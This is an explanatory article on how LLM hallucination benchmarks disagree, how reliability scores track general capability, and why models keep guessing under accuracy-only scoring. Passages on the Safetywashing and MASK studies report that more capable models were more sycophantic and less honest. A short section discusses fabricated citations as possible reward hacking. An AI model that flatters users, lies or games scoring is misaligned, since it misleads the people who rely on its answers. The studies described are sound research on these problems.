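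Models also often fail to notice missing information in the computer logs. GPT-5.5 and o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, were each wrong on 23% of the questions that the log couldn't answer, although both almost always recognized unanswerable questions in the grid rooms. How well a model recognizes unanswerable questions in a simple setting is thus a poor guide to how well it will recognize them when it has to search through 50,000 characters of text.

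A model can also hallucinate more when the same world is presented in a different format. In the grid rooms, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 6.8% with a list of objects and 13.6% with a map drawn in text characters. The benchmark defines these errors as hallucinations, but they are also failures under a change of presentation.

Fan and colleagues would not count all of HalluWorld's errors as hallucinations, because they exclude faulty reasoning. If a model understands the flood's rules but miscalculates where the water will go, it has hallucinated by Liu and colleagues' definition but not by Fan and colleagues'.

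### Where the rankings agree, and where they reverse

Two sets of similar questions with the same scoring rule can rank models almost identically. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it found a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions.

HalluWorld's settings differ more from one another but still rank models similarly. For the 12 models with results in all three settings, the rank correlations between settings range from 0.83 to 0.87. These values are high partly because the group includes both strong and weak models, and partly because the experiment allowed reasoning models many more tokens than ordinary ones. Among the six reasoning models, the correlation between grid rooms and chess falls to 0.37, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 ranks second in one and sixth in the other.

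Models are harder to compare across two benchmarks, because few appear in the published results of both. The leading models on AA-Omniscience in late 2026, for example, are newer than those in Vectara's announcement of its latest dataset. GPT-5 and Grok 4 appear in the launch results of both benchmarks. Grok 4 had the lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but in its announcement Vectara said only that both models exceeded 10%, not which had the lower rate.

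HalluHard tested several models from Vectara's announcement. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, was close behind the leader on Vectara's test, but on HalluHard it did worse than three models it had beaten.

| Model | Vectara, share of summaries | HalluHard, average without search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not far above 3.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | above 10% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 65.6% |
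| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 61.9% |

DeepSeek's HalluHard figure is for the version without reasoning, but the reasoning version did no better, at 76.8%. Programming accounts for part of the difference. Without it, DeepSeek would average 78.5% and the other three between 72% and 75%. The order would stay the same, so the reversal doesn't depend on the different rule for code. The order probably reverses because the tests require different abilities. Vectara's test requires a model to stay within a text it is given, while HalluHard without search requires it to remember what a source says, or to recognize that it doesn't remember.

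Another reversal has more to do with how the rates are calculated. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience but a higher one on HalluHard, 79.5% compared with 64.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Haiku's low rate on AA-Omniscience came largely from declining to answer so often, whereas HalluHard divides by the number of claims made. Nearly the same share of the answers each model gave on AA-Omniscience were wrong, so most of the reversal disappears when the rates use similar denominators.

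A developer's own figures can also change without any new model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. During the day, the model's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

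### Detectors that disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the detectors. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared automatic ways of detecting hallucinations in dialogue and question answering. The simplest methods count the words that a response shares with its source. Others compare meanings, use a trained classifier, or generate questions about the response and look for the answers in the source. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge responses directly.

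Most of the scoring methods correlated weakly or not at all with one another, and only GPT-4 agreed with human labels fairly consistently. GPT-4 scored from 0.66 to 0.84 on five sets of labeled responses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets between 0.50 and 0.56. A trained classifier scored up to 0.83 on dialogues like those in its training data but only about 0.5 on other data. A consistency checker, measured on a slightly different scale, averaged 0.50, the same as chance.

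Two detectors can also appear to agree when neither is useful. If 80 of 100 responses contain a hallucination, a detector that flags every one is right 80% of the time, and it agrees perfectly with any other detector that does the same. Kulkarni and colleagues found this pattern in two of their datasets.

Many of these methods are older than the judges in today's leading benchmarks, and they do not include HHEM, so the results support using language models as judges more than they undermine current leaderboards. But newer language models also make many detection errors. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, inserted errors into factual texts and asked 14 models to find the altered ones. In a test where guessing would get about 50%, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 84%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. On records of AI agents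 at work, the best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. The models checking factual texts had to rely largely on their own knowledge, which is harder than comparing a summary with its source.

Detector errors can hide differences between models. Suppose a detector catches 80% of summaries that contain hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. A model that hallucinates in 2% of its summaries would have a measured rate of 6.5%, and one that hallucinates in 10% would have a measured rate of 12.5%. The second model hallucinates five times as often, but its measured rate is only about twice as high. The models' ranking stays the same as long as the detector has the same error rates for both. If it wrongly flags one model's writing style more often, the ranking can change.

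### One property or several

Better detectors and matching totals would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not all. Fan and colleagues compared two kinds of hallucination in a small experiment, using the same question templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to make up answers about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure papers because these, unlike invented ones, leave some traces in the training data.

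The evidence favors treating hallucination as several related properties. Staying faithful to a supplied text, recalling what a source says, keeping track of a changing situation and recognizing missing information are different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. The skills are partly related, since the same models tend to do well across HalluWorld's three settings. It is uncertain how closely they are related among today's best models, because the main benchmarks have published results for so few of the same models. For someone choosing a model to summarize contracts, a low hallucination rate on summaries of long, complex documents is more relevant than a low rate on AA-Omniscience.

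## How closely each score follows general capability

Someone choosing a model is more likely to look at a general ranking than to compare separate tests of summaries, long answers and reworded questions. The ranking is a good guide to reliability only if reliability rises with general capability. To test this, researchers combine many ordinary benchmarks into one capability score and measure how closely a reliability score follows it. Some reliability scores follow it as closely as another capability test would, some hardly follow it at all, and a few get worse as capability rises.

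### Combining many benchmarks into one score

The usual method is principal component analysis, which summarizes many columns of numbers in a few. In this invented example, the capability score combines only the first three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Capability score | Factual accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 2.04 | 62% | 50% |
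| 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 1.24 | 48% | 30% |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 75 | 0.38 | 55% | 70% |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 60 | −1.61 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 65 | −2.06 | 31% | 60% |

1. Standardize each test by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Model 1's 80 in mathematics becomes (80 − 60)/14.1 = 1.41.
2. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the weighted sums of the standardized scores differ as much as possible between models. Here the weights are 0.62 for mathematics, 0.57 for coding and 0.54 for science.
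3. Project each model onto the component, which means multiplying its standardized scores by the weights and adding them up. Model 1 gets 0.62 × 1.41 + 0.57 × 0.71 + 0.54 × 1.41 = 2.04.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and a reliability score, arranged so that higher is better.

Across the same five models, the capability score has a rank correlation of 0.9 with factual accuracy but only 0.1 with a low hallucination rate.

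The first component accounts for 85% of the variance in the three tests, because models that do well on one mostly do well on the others. In general, if every pair of b tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (b − 1)r)/b.

With unrelated tests the share would be only 1/b, and no single score could summarize them well.

### How closely ordinary benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks in its public database (its description of the analysis gives the number of benchmarks as 15). The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding fairly well.

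This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. Its correlation with individual benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the index uses those benchmarks as inputs.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result from factor analysis, a related method for finding variation the benchmarks share. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark correlated above 0.76 with this factor, so the factor accounts for at least 58% (0.76²) of the variance in each.

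General capability doesn't explain all the variation in benchmark scores, however. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and the second is much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models score high on the second component if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

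The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. The essay treats the second component as weak evidence that developers work on abilities separately, because Anthropic had focused on agents and coding, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If developers do work this way, reliability will rise with capability only while they also work on reliability, and a correlation found in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

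### Truthfulness and attacks in 26 chat models

The broadest comparison of this kind is more than two years old. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated capability scores for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and correlated them with scores on common safety tests. "Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The models ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, with a capability score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, with 4.85. All are far weaker than today's leading models.

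The table shows the rank correlations most relevant to reliability. A positive number means that more capable models tended to do better.

| Test | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing a true answer over a common misconception | 0.81 |
| ANLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another, on examples designed to fool models | 0.82 |
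| AdvGLUE | Answering correctly despite typos, word swaps and paraphrases | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same under stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite manipulative prompts | −0.31 |
| TAP, automated jailbreaks | The same, with prompts that another model refines | −0.43 |
| GCG, automated jailbreaks | The same, with a computed string of characters added | −0.28 |
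| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −0.67 |

For TruthfulQA, 0.81 is almost exactly what one would expect from another capability test. The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If every pair had exactly that correlation, their first component would account for 70% of the variance, close to the 71% that Ren and colleagues found. A thirteenth test with the same correlation to each of the 12 would have a correlation with the combined score of

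12 × 0.675 / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) ≈ 0.81.

TruthfulQA scores also correlated at 0.83 with training compute. A developer could therefore raise its score just by training a larger model. The study used a multiple-choice version that counts only correct choices, so the scores don't show whether a model can detect its own uncertainty or is just guessing.

The tests of altered text use examples chosen or changed to fool particular models, often BERT and its relatives, so they don't measure natural distribution shift. A good score on AdvGLUE shows that a newer model can handle attacks aimed at an older one, but not that it can handle next year's topics or a different group of users.

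These scores are also accuracies on altered questions, not corrected for accuracy on the originals. The original GLUE tasks correlated with capability at 0.62, about the same as AdvGLUE at 0.66, so altering the questions did little to make the benchmark independent of capability. This resembles the "accuracy on the line" pattern for natural distribution shifts, in which better models score higher on both the original and shifted versions.

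Image models showed a similar contrast. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, correlated at 0.98 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while resistance to tiny calculated pixel changes correlated at −0.42. ImageNet-A comes closer to testing natural shift than any of the language tests, although it is unusual because its photographs were selected to be hard.

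With 26 independent models, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.39 only one time in 20. Two of the three jailbreak correlations are weaker than that, so they are compatible with no relation. The sycophancy correlation is too strong to dismiss this way. More capable models in this group were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

### Why two measures of calibration disagree

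Ren and colleagues also compared two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its results. For these comparisons, they used accuracy on MMLU instead of the combined capability score. Across the chat models, the correlation with MMLU accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and only 0.20 for RMS calibration error. A company could report a better Brier score as evidence of better calibration when its model had mainly become more accurate.

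The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If c is the confidence in an answer and p(c) is the share of answers with that confidence that are right, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))].

E is the average over all answers. The first term, calibration, is zero when confidence always matches accuracy, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second term, refinement, is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

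Four invented models show how the parts combine.

| Confidence and results | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure of every answer, right on 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% sure of every answer, right on 60% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 90% sure of half and right on 90% of them, 30% sure of the rest and right on 30% | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
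| 85% sure of every answer, right on 95% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.058 |

The last model has by far the best Brier score, even though its confidence is off by 10 points and the first model's is exactly right. For a model that gives every answer the same confidence, the refinement term is a(1 − a), where a is accuracy. Raising accuracy from 60% to 95% reduces that term by 0.19, while 20 points of overconfidence add only 0.04 to the score. The Brier score therefore mostly ranks models by accuracy when their accuracies differ widely.

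Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for comparing models. It removes the effect of accuracy, but it also leaves out discrimination, which matters more for reducing hallucinations. The first and third models have the same accuracy and no calibration error, but only the third model's confidence would help a user avoid mistakes.

The correlation between calibration error and capability was also low for image models (0.15) and for base models (0.025), which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. Chat models had 11.5% more calibration error than base models on average, so chat training seems to affect calibration more than capability does.

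### AA-Omniscience and the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes both a hallucination test, AA-Omniscience, and a general ranking, the Intelligence Index. When Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience in 2025, the index combined ten other benchmarks in areas such as science, coding and mathematics, so the two scores had no benchmarks in common.

The AA-Omniscience paper concludes that overall intelligence does not reliably predict either strong factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did well on the intelligence index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, because they often guessed instead of declining to answer. By contrast, Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which have broader capabilities, mainly because it gave fewer wrong answers.

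These exceptions show that the ranking can mislead a buyer, but the overall relation could still be strong. Jackson and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other but didn't give a correlation. Suppose two rankings of their 36 models were identical except that, within each of two pairs, models 20 places apart had swapped positions. The rank correlation would still be 0.79, but a buyer interested in one of those four models would be badly misled.

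The net score also combines accuracy and hallucination rate, which relate differently to model size. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models clearly tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than others of similar or greater size. Size is only a rough measure of capability, but the difference between the two patterns is consistent with the named exceptions. Their positions depended mostly on how often they guessed, which their general ability did not predict.

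Two recent upgrades show that capability and hallucination rate can rise together. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. When Claude Fable 5 set a record on the benchmark in June 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed the record to high accuracy, not to few hallucinations. Its successor, Fable 5.1, gained 4 points on the Intelligence Index while its hallucination rate rose by 9 points. Part of each increase in hallucination rate may have come from the smaller number of questions the newer model missed, and two upgrades by one company are too few to establish a general correlation.

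Any correlation calculated today between the Intelligence Index and AA-Omniscience partly compares the benchmark with itself, because the index has included AA-Omniscience since version 4.0. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 8% of the index's weight to accuracy on the benchmark and 4% to avoiding hallucinations. In version 5.0.1, those weights are 10% and 5%.

The overlap is small but can affect close rankings. Fable 5.1 is right on about 68% of the questions and has a hallucination rate of about 69%, while Gemini 4 Carbon is right on about 59% and has a rate of 11%. Carbon therefore loses 0.9 index points on accuracy and gains 2.9 on hallucination, for a net gain of 2. In September 2026 only 5 points separated the highest model on the index from the fifth. To remove the overlap, one can subtract the benchmark's contribution and rescale the rest:

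index without AA-Omniscience = (I − 0.10A − 0.05(100 − H))/0.85,

where I is the index, A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, all on a scale from 0 to 100. For Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting, this changes a score of 49 to about 48.

### Whether removing accuracy removes the link

These results suggest that scores that give credit for right answers tend to follow capability, while scores that remove that credit often do not. TruthfulQA, altered-text accuracy and the Brier score give this credit, and calibration error removes it. AA-Omniscience has a score of each kind.

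Part of this follows from how the scores are calculated. If a model never declines to answer and never gets a partially correct grade, its net score is 2A − 100, where A is its accuracy in percent. The net score therefore ranks such models exactly as accuracy does, and their hallucination rates would all be 100%, whatever their accuracy. The more often models decline, the more information the net score can add to accuracy.

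Robustness scores also differ in how much they reflect general capability. Accuracy on shifted data includes it, the robustness gap subtracts part of it, and effective robustness is designed to remove it.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. The score for resistance to sycophancy gives no direct credit for capability, but it had a strong negative correlation with capability in the 26 chat models. In the MASK study of lying, models trained with more computation also tended to be less honest. A score that doesn't include accuracy can therefore still be predictable from capability, with more capable models scoring lower.

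Some accuracy scores, however, hardly follow the general ranking. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on puzzles that require completing a grid of figures. Accuracy on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, while the combined score from all their tests correlated at 0.86 with that average. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a test scored only on right and wrong answers can apparently still measure something that the usual composites miss. Accuracy scores follow general capability most dependably when the reliability test uses the same kinds of task as the capability score, as TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE do.

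Robustness gaps may also correlate weakly with capability in part because they are measured imprecisely. Suppose two tests have 500 questions each and a model gets about 80% right on both. Each accuracy then has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 2.5 points if the errors are independent. If the models' true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points, a true correlation of 0.6 with capability would appear as about 0.46. With 30 questions per test, the number of AIME 2024 problems in ThinkBench, it would appear as about 0.17. Noise weakens the correlation between accuracy and capability much less, because models differ far more in accuracy than in their gaps.

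### What else can distort the correlations

How closely a score follows general capability depends heavily on which models a study includes. Epoch AI points out that one benchmark in its database covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so their ranking can differ much more from test to test.

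A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If a correlation is r in a wide group, and a narrower group has only k times the spread in capability, the correlation in the narrower group is about

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²),

assuming a straight-line relation with equal scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 with half the spread and to 0.37 with three-tenths of it. HalluWorld showed a drop of this kind, when the correlation between its grid rooms and chess settings fell to 0.37 among reasoning models alone.

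A study that includes both tiny and leading models can show that a reliability score generally improves with capability, but that result won't help a company choose among five leading models. A weak correlation between capability and the score among those five also doesn't show that a much smaller model would be just as reliable.

Tests that are too easy can also distort the result. When several models score between 97% and 100%, as on the altered MAWPS and MultiArith problems, their order depends largely on luck and mistakes in the answer key, which weakens any correlation. Easy tests can also create a correlation. If strong models get nearly everything right on both the original and the altered questions, their robustness gaps must be close to zero, even if they would be brittle on harder questions. Weaker models still have room to lose points, so more capable models appear more robust.

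Most of the calculations also treat models as independent, but they usually aren't. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page counts the release as five models because it has five effort settings, with index scores from 38 to 50. All five share training data and behave similarly in most ways. Suppose a study includes five releases with five settings each, and the settings of one release have a correlation of 0.8 with one another. The 25 entries then contain about as much information as 25/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or six, independent models. To rule out chance by the usual standard, a correlation between two scores would have to be about 0.8 with six independent models, compared with 0.4 with 25.

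Models from one developer can also closely resemble each other. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched. A sample with many Anthropic models could make low hallucination seem to result from any other trait those models share, such as skill at agent tasks. Epoch AI reduces the problem in its component analysis by keeping only the best score among a model's reasoning settings. Researchers can also repeat the calculation, leaving out one developer at a time.

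Capability scores from different dates may not be comparable either. The same model, Fable 5.1, scored 66 at maximum effort in September 2026 and 49 on version 5.0 of the index. For this reason, Raschka (2026) records the version and date of each index score in his online gallery of model designs. Mixing versions in a study would make a change in the tests look like a difference between models.

Finally, capability and reliability may both rise over time without one causing the other. Newer models tend to have more training computation, better data and more training aimed specifically at hallucination. A partial correlation estimates how much of a relation remains when a third quantity, z, is held fixed:

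r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

If robustness and low hallucination correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability would be (0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7)/0.51, or 0. The two would be moderately correlated across all models, but a model that was unusually robust for its capability would be no less likely to hallucinate than other equally capable models.

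In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers from 79 models for hallucination and for imagination, meaning new content that the prompt allows. More imaginative models hallucinated less, with a correlation of −0.41. Controlling for release date or answer length barely changed the correlation, but controlling for capability weakened it to −0.09.

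However, the capability control may have removed too much. For models without an outside rating, Tang and colleagues estimated capability from those models' other imagination scores, so controlling for capability partly controlled for imagination. Some links between specific types of imagination and hallucination also remained after the control. For example, models that were better at drawing analogies were less likely to treat a fact about one thing as true of another.

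## Why a more capable model can go on guessing

Larger models tend to get more facts right on AA-Omniscience, but they don't consistently guess less when they lack the answer. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offered an explanation in a September 2025 preprint and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that learning to predict text makes a model prone to producing plausible falsehoods, even if all its training data is true. Later training could remove this tendency, but developers select models largely by accuracy, and guessing raises accuracy.

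### Producing valid text and recognizing it

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It ends up assigning a probability to every possible text, and Kalai and colleagues use these probabilities to turn the model into a judge of validity. They divide plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Half the texts in the judge's test are valid and appear in proportion to their frequency in the source of the training data. The other half are errors picked at random. Their theorem is

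err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts for each error. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays.
- δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total probability of those texts in the source. This is a weaker requirement than calibrated confidence, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0.

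The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes a judge can make, which are accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. The judge accepts an error only if the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, which is twice the error's share of the test. For the texts the judge rejects, the model's total probability matches the source's to within δ. Valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, so the rest must go to errors. The factor of 2 applies here too, because each valid text's share of the test is half its probability under the source.

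Suppose users ask for ten people's birthdays equally often, and the source always gives a date. A model has learned eight of the birthdays but has no information about the other two. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The table compares two ways of handling the unknown birthdays.

| | Picks a random date | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
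| Judge's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Valid responses per error | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| δ | 0 | 20% |
| Lower bound on errors | 19.5% | none |
| Actual errors | 19.9% | 0 |

In both cases the judge rejects the correct dates for the two unknown people, which make up half the test items on a fifth of the questions. The model that declines to answer makes no errors, but it outputs "I don't know" where the source would give a date, so its δ is 20%.

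If δ is not 0, the model would predict the source better if its probabilities for all accepted texts were multiplied by a common factor and the total then rescaled to 1. Pretraining should find an improvement this simple, so it usually leaves δ small. A chart in OpenAI's preprint shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

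### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from its regular patterns, but knowing one person's birthday doesn't help it predict another's. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 birthday statements. Of these, 800 are about celebrities who each appear several times, and 200 are about people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 20%. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't mention the person it was about. A new statement from the same source is in nearly the same position, so it has about a 20% chance of being about someone absent from the training data. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed.

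A calibrated model states birthdays as often as its source does, even when it has never seen them, and it gets nearly all of the unseen ones wrong, so its error rate is about 20%. The errors don't have to involve the people mentioned once, whose birthdays it may have memorized. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that memorizes every fact it has seen and guesses the rest, and its error rate is close to the lower bound.

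The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N allows for chance in the sample. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0, the guaranteed floor for birthdays is about 8% for a million statements and 18% for 100 million. For 1,000 statements, the formula guarantees nothing.

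In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, which fits the role of δ in the theorem.

Singletons don't explain every invented fact. Kalai and colleagues point out that models often invent references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places and so should have a low singleton rate. They suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. A better model could fix such errors, but no model, however capable, can work out a random birthday it has never seen.

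### When guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be a useful assistant, and they could teach it to decline when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks to see whether declining would improve a model's scores. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives some, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could count as an unhelpful reply and score 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

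If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, an answer with probability q of being right earns q points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining whenever q is above 0, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

As with the penalties compared for AA-Omniscience, penalizing errors sets a confidence level above which answering scores better on average than declining. To set that level at t, an examiner subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each error. The average score for answering is then (q − t)/(1 − t), where q is the probability that the answer is correct. A model that is 60% sure should answer in the first two rows below and decline in the others.

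| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3 |

(The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) Awarding t points for declining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

School exams have long used penalties for wrong answers, and AA-Omniscience already uses one. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks instead of relying on separate hallucination tests. With an open rubric, the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

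### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI illustrates the effect of guessing by comparing o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues retested both models, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction never to abstain. They call the newer model GPT-5-mini. All figures are percentages of questions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
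|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's page | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| *Nature*, plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

On OpenAI's figures, o4-mini wins by 2 points on accuracy, but a penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

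The repeat test shows that the large difference in errors came mainly from how often the models guessed. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini was wrong almost as often as o4-mini and slightly more accurate. Its earlier caution was also justified. Without the instruction to guess, about 43% of its answers were right. With it, the model answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Assuming its other results stayed the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

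Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. Each of four leading models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its answers agreed and declined to answer if they didn't. Scores are per 100 questions, without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
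|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

On plain questions, the check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. With the rules stated, the check raised every score. The gains in the middle column come partly from a change in procedure, because when told to guess, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

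### Objections and replies

In a talk about the OpenAI preprint, Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, asked how there can be a lower bound on hallucination if a model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. In the birthday example, the theorem still holds for a model that declines, but δ becomes large enough to make the bound uninformative. The preprint therefore describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could decline everything else and never hallucinate. Pretraining alone can't explain why finished assistants still guess, so the argument about them depends on the incentives in later training.

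*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects those incentives as the cause. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and declining but only computes the next token, and that rewards affect the style of what it generates. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more likely. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the plain questions but 1.5% when told to guess. That instruction greatly changed the number of false answers, whether or not declining counts as a choice.

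Scoring incentives could also accompany guessing without causing it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi had predicted the largest increase where models had the most incentive to make up a source, but this did not happen. The models might have produced the same results simply because they had learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the rewards during training, as some studies that train models to abstain do.

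*Paper close reading*, an online commentary on the preprint's opening pages, notes that leading models now hallucinate less even though their benchmark scores have kept rising, which seems odd if those benchmarks reward guessing. When its author repeated the preprint's request for Adam Kalai's birthday, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 replied that they didn't know, while DeepSeek's chat model invented dates until the prompt explicitly allowed it to say it didn't know. Developers evidently can reduce guessing under the present benchmarks, so accuracy scores are at most one of several influences on guessing.

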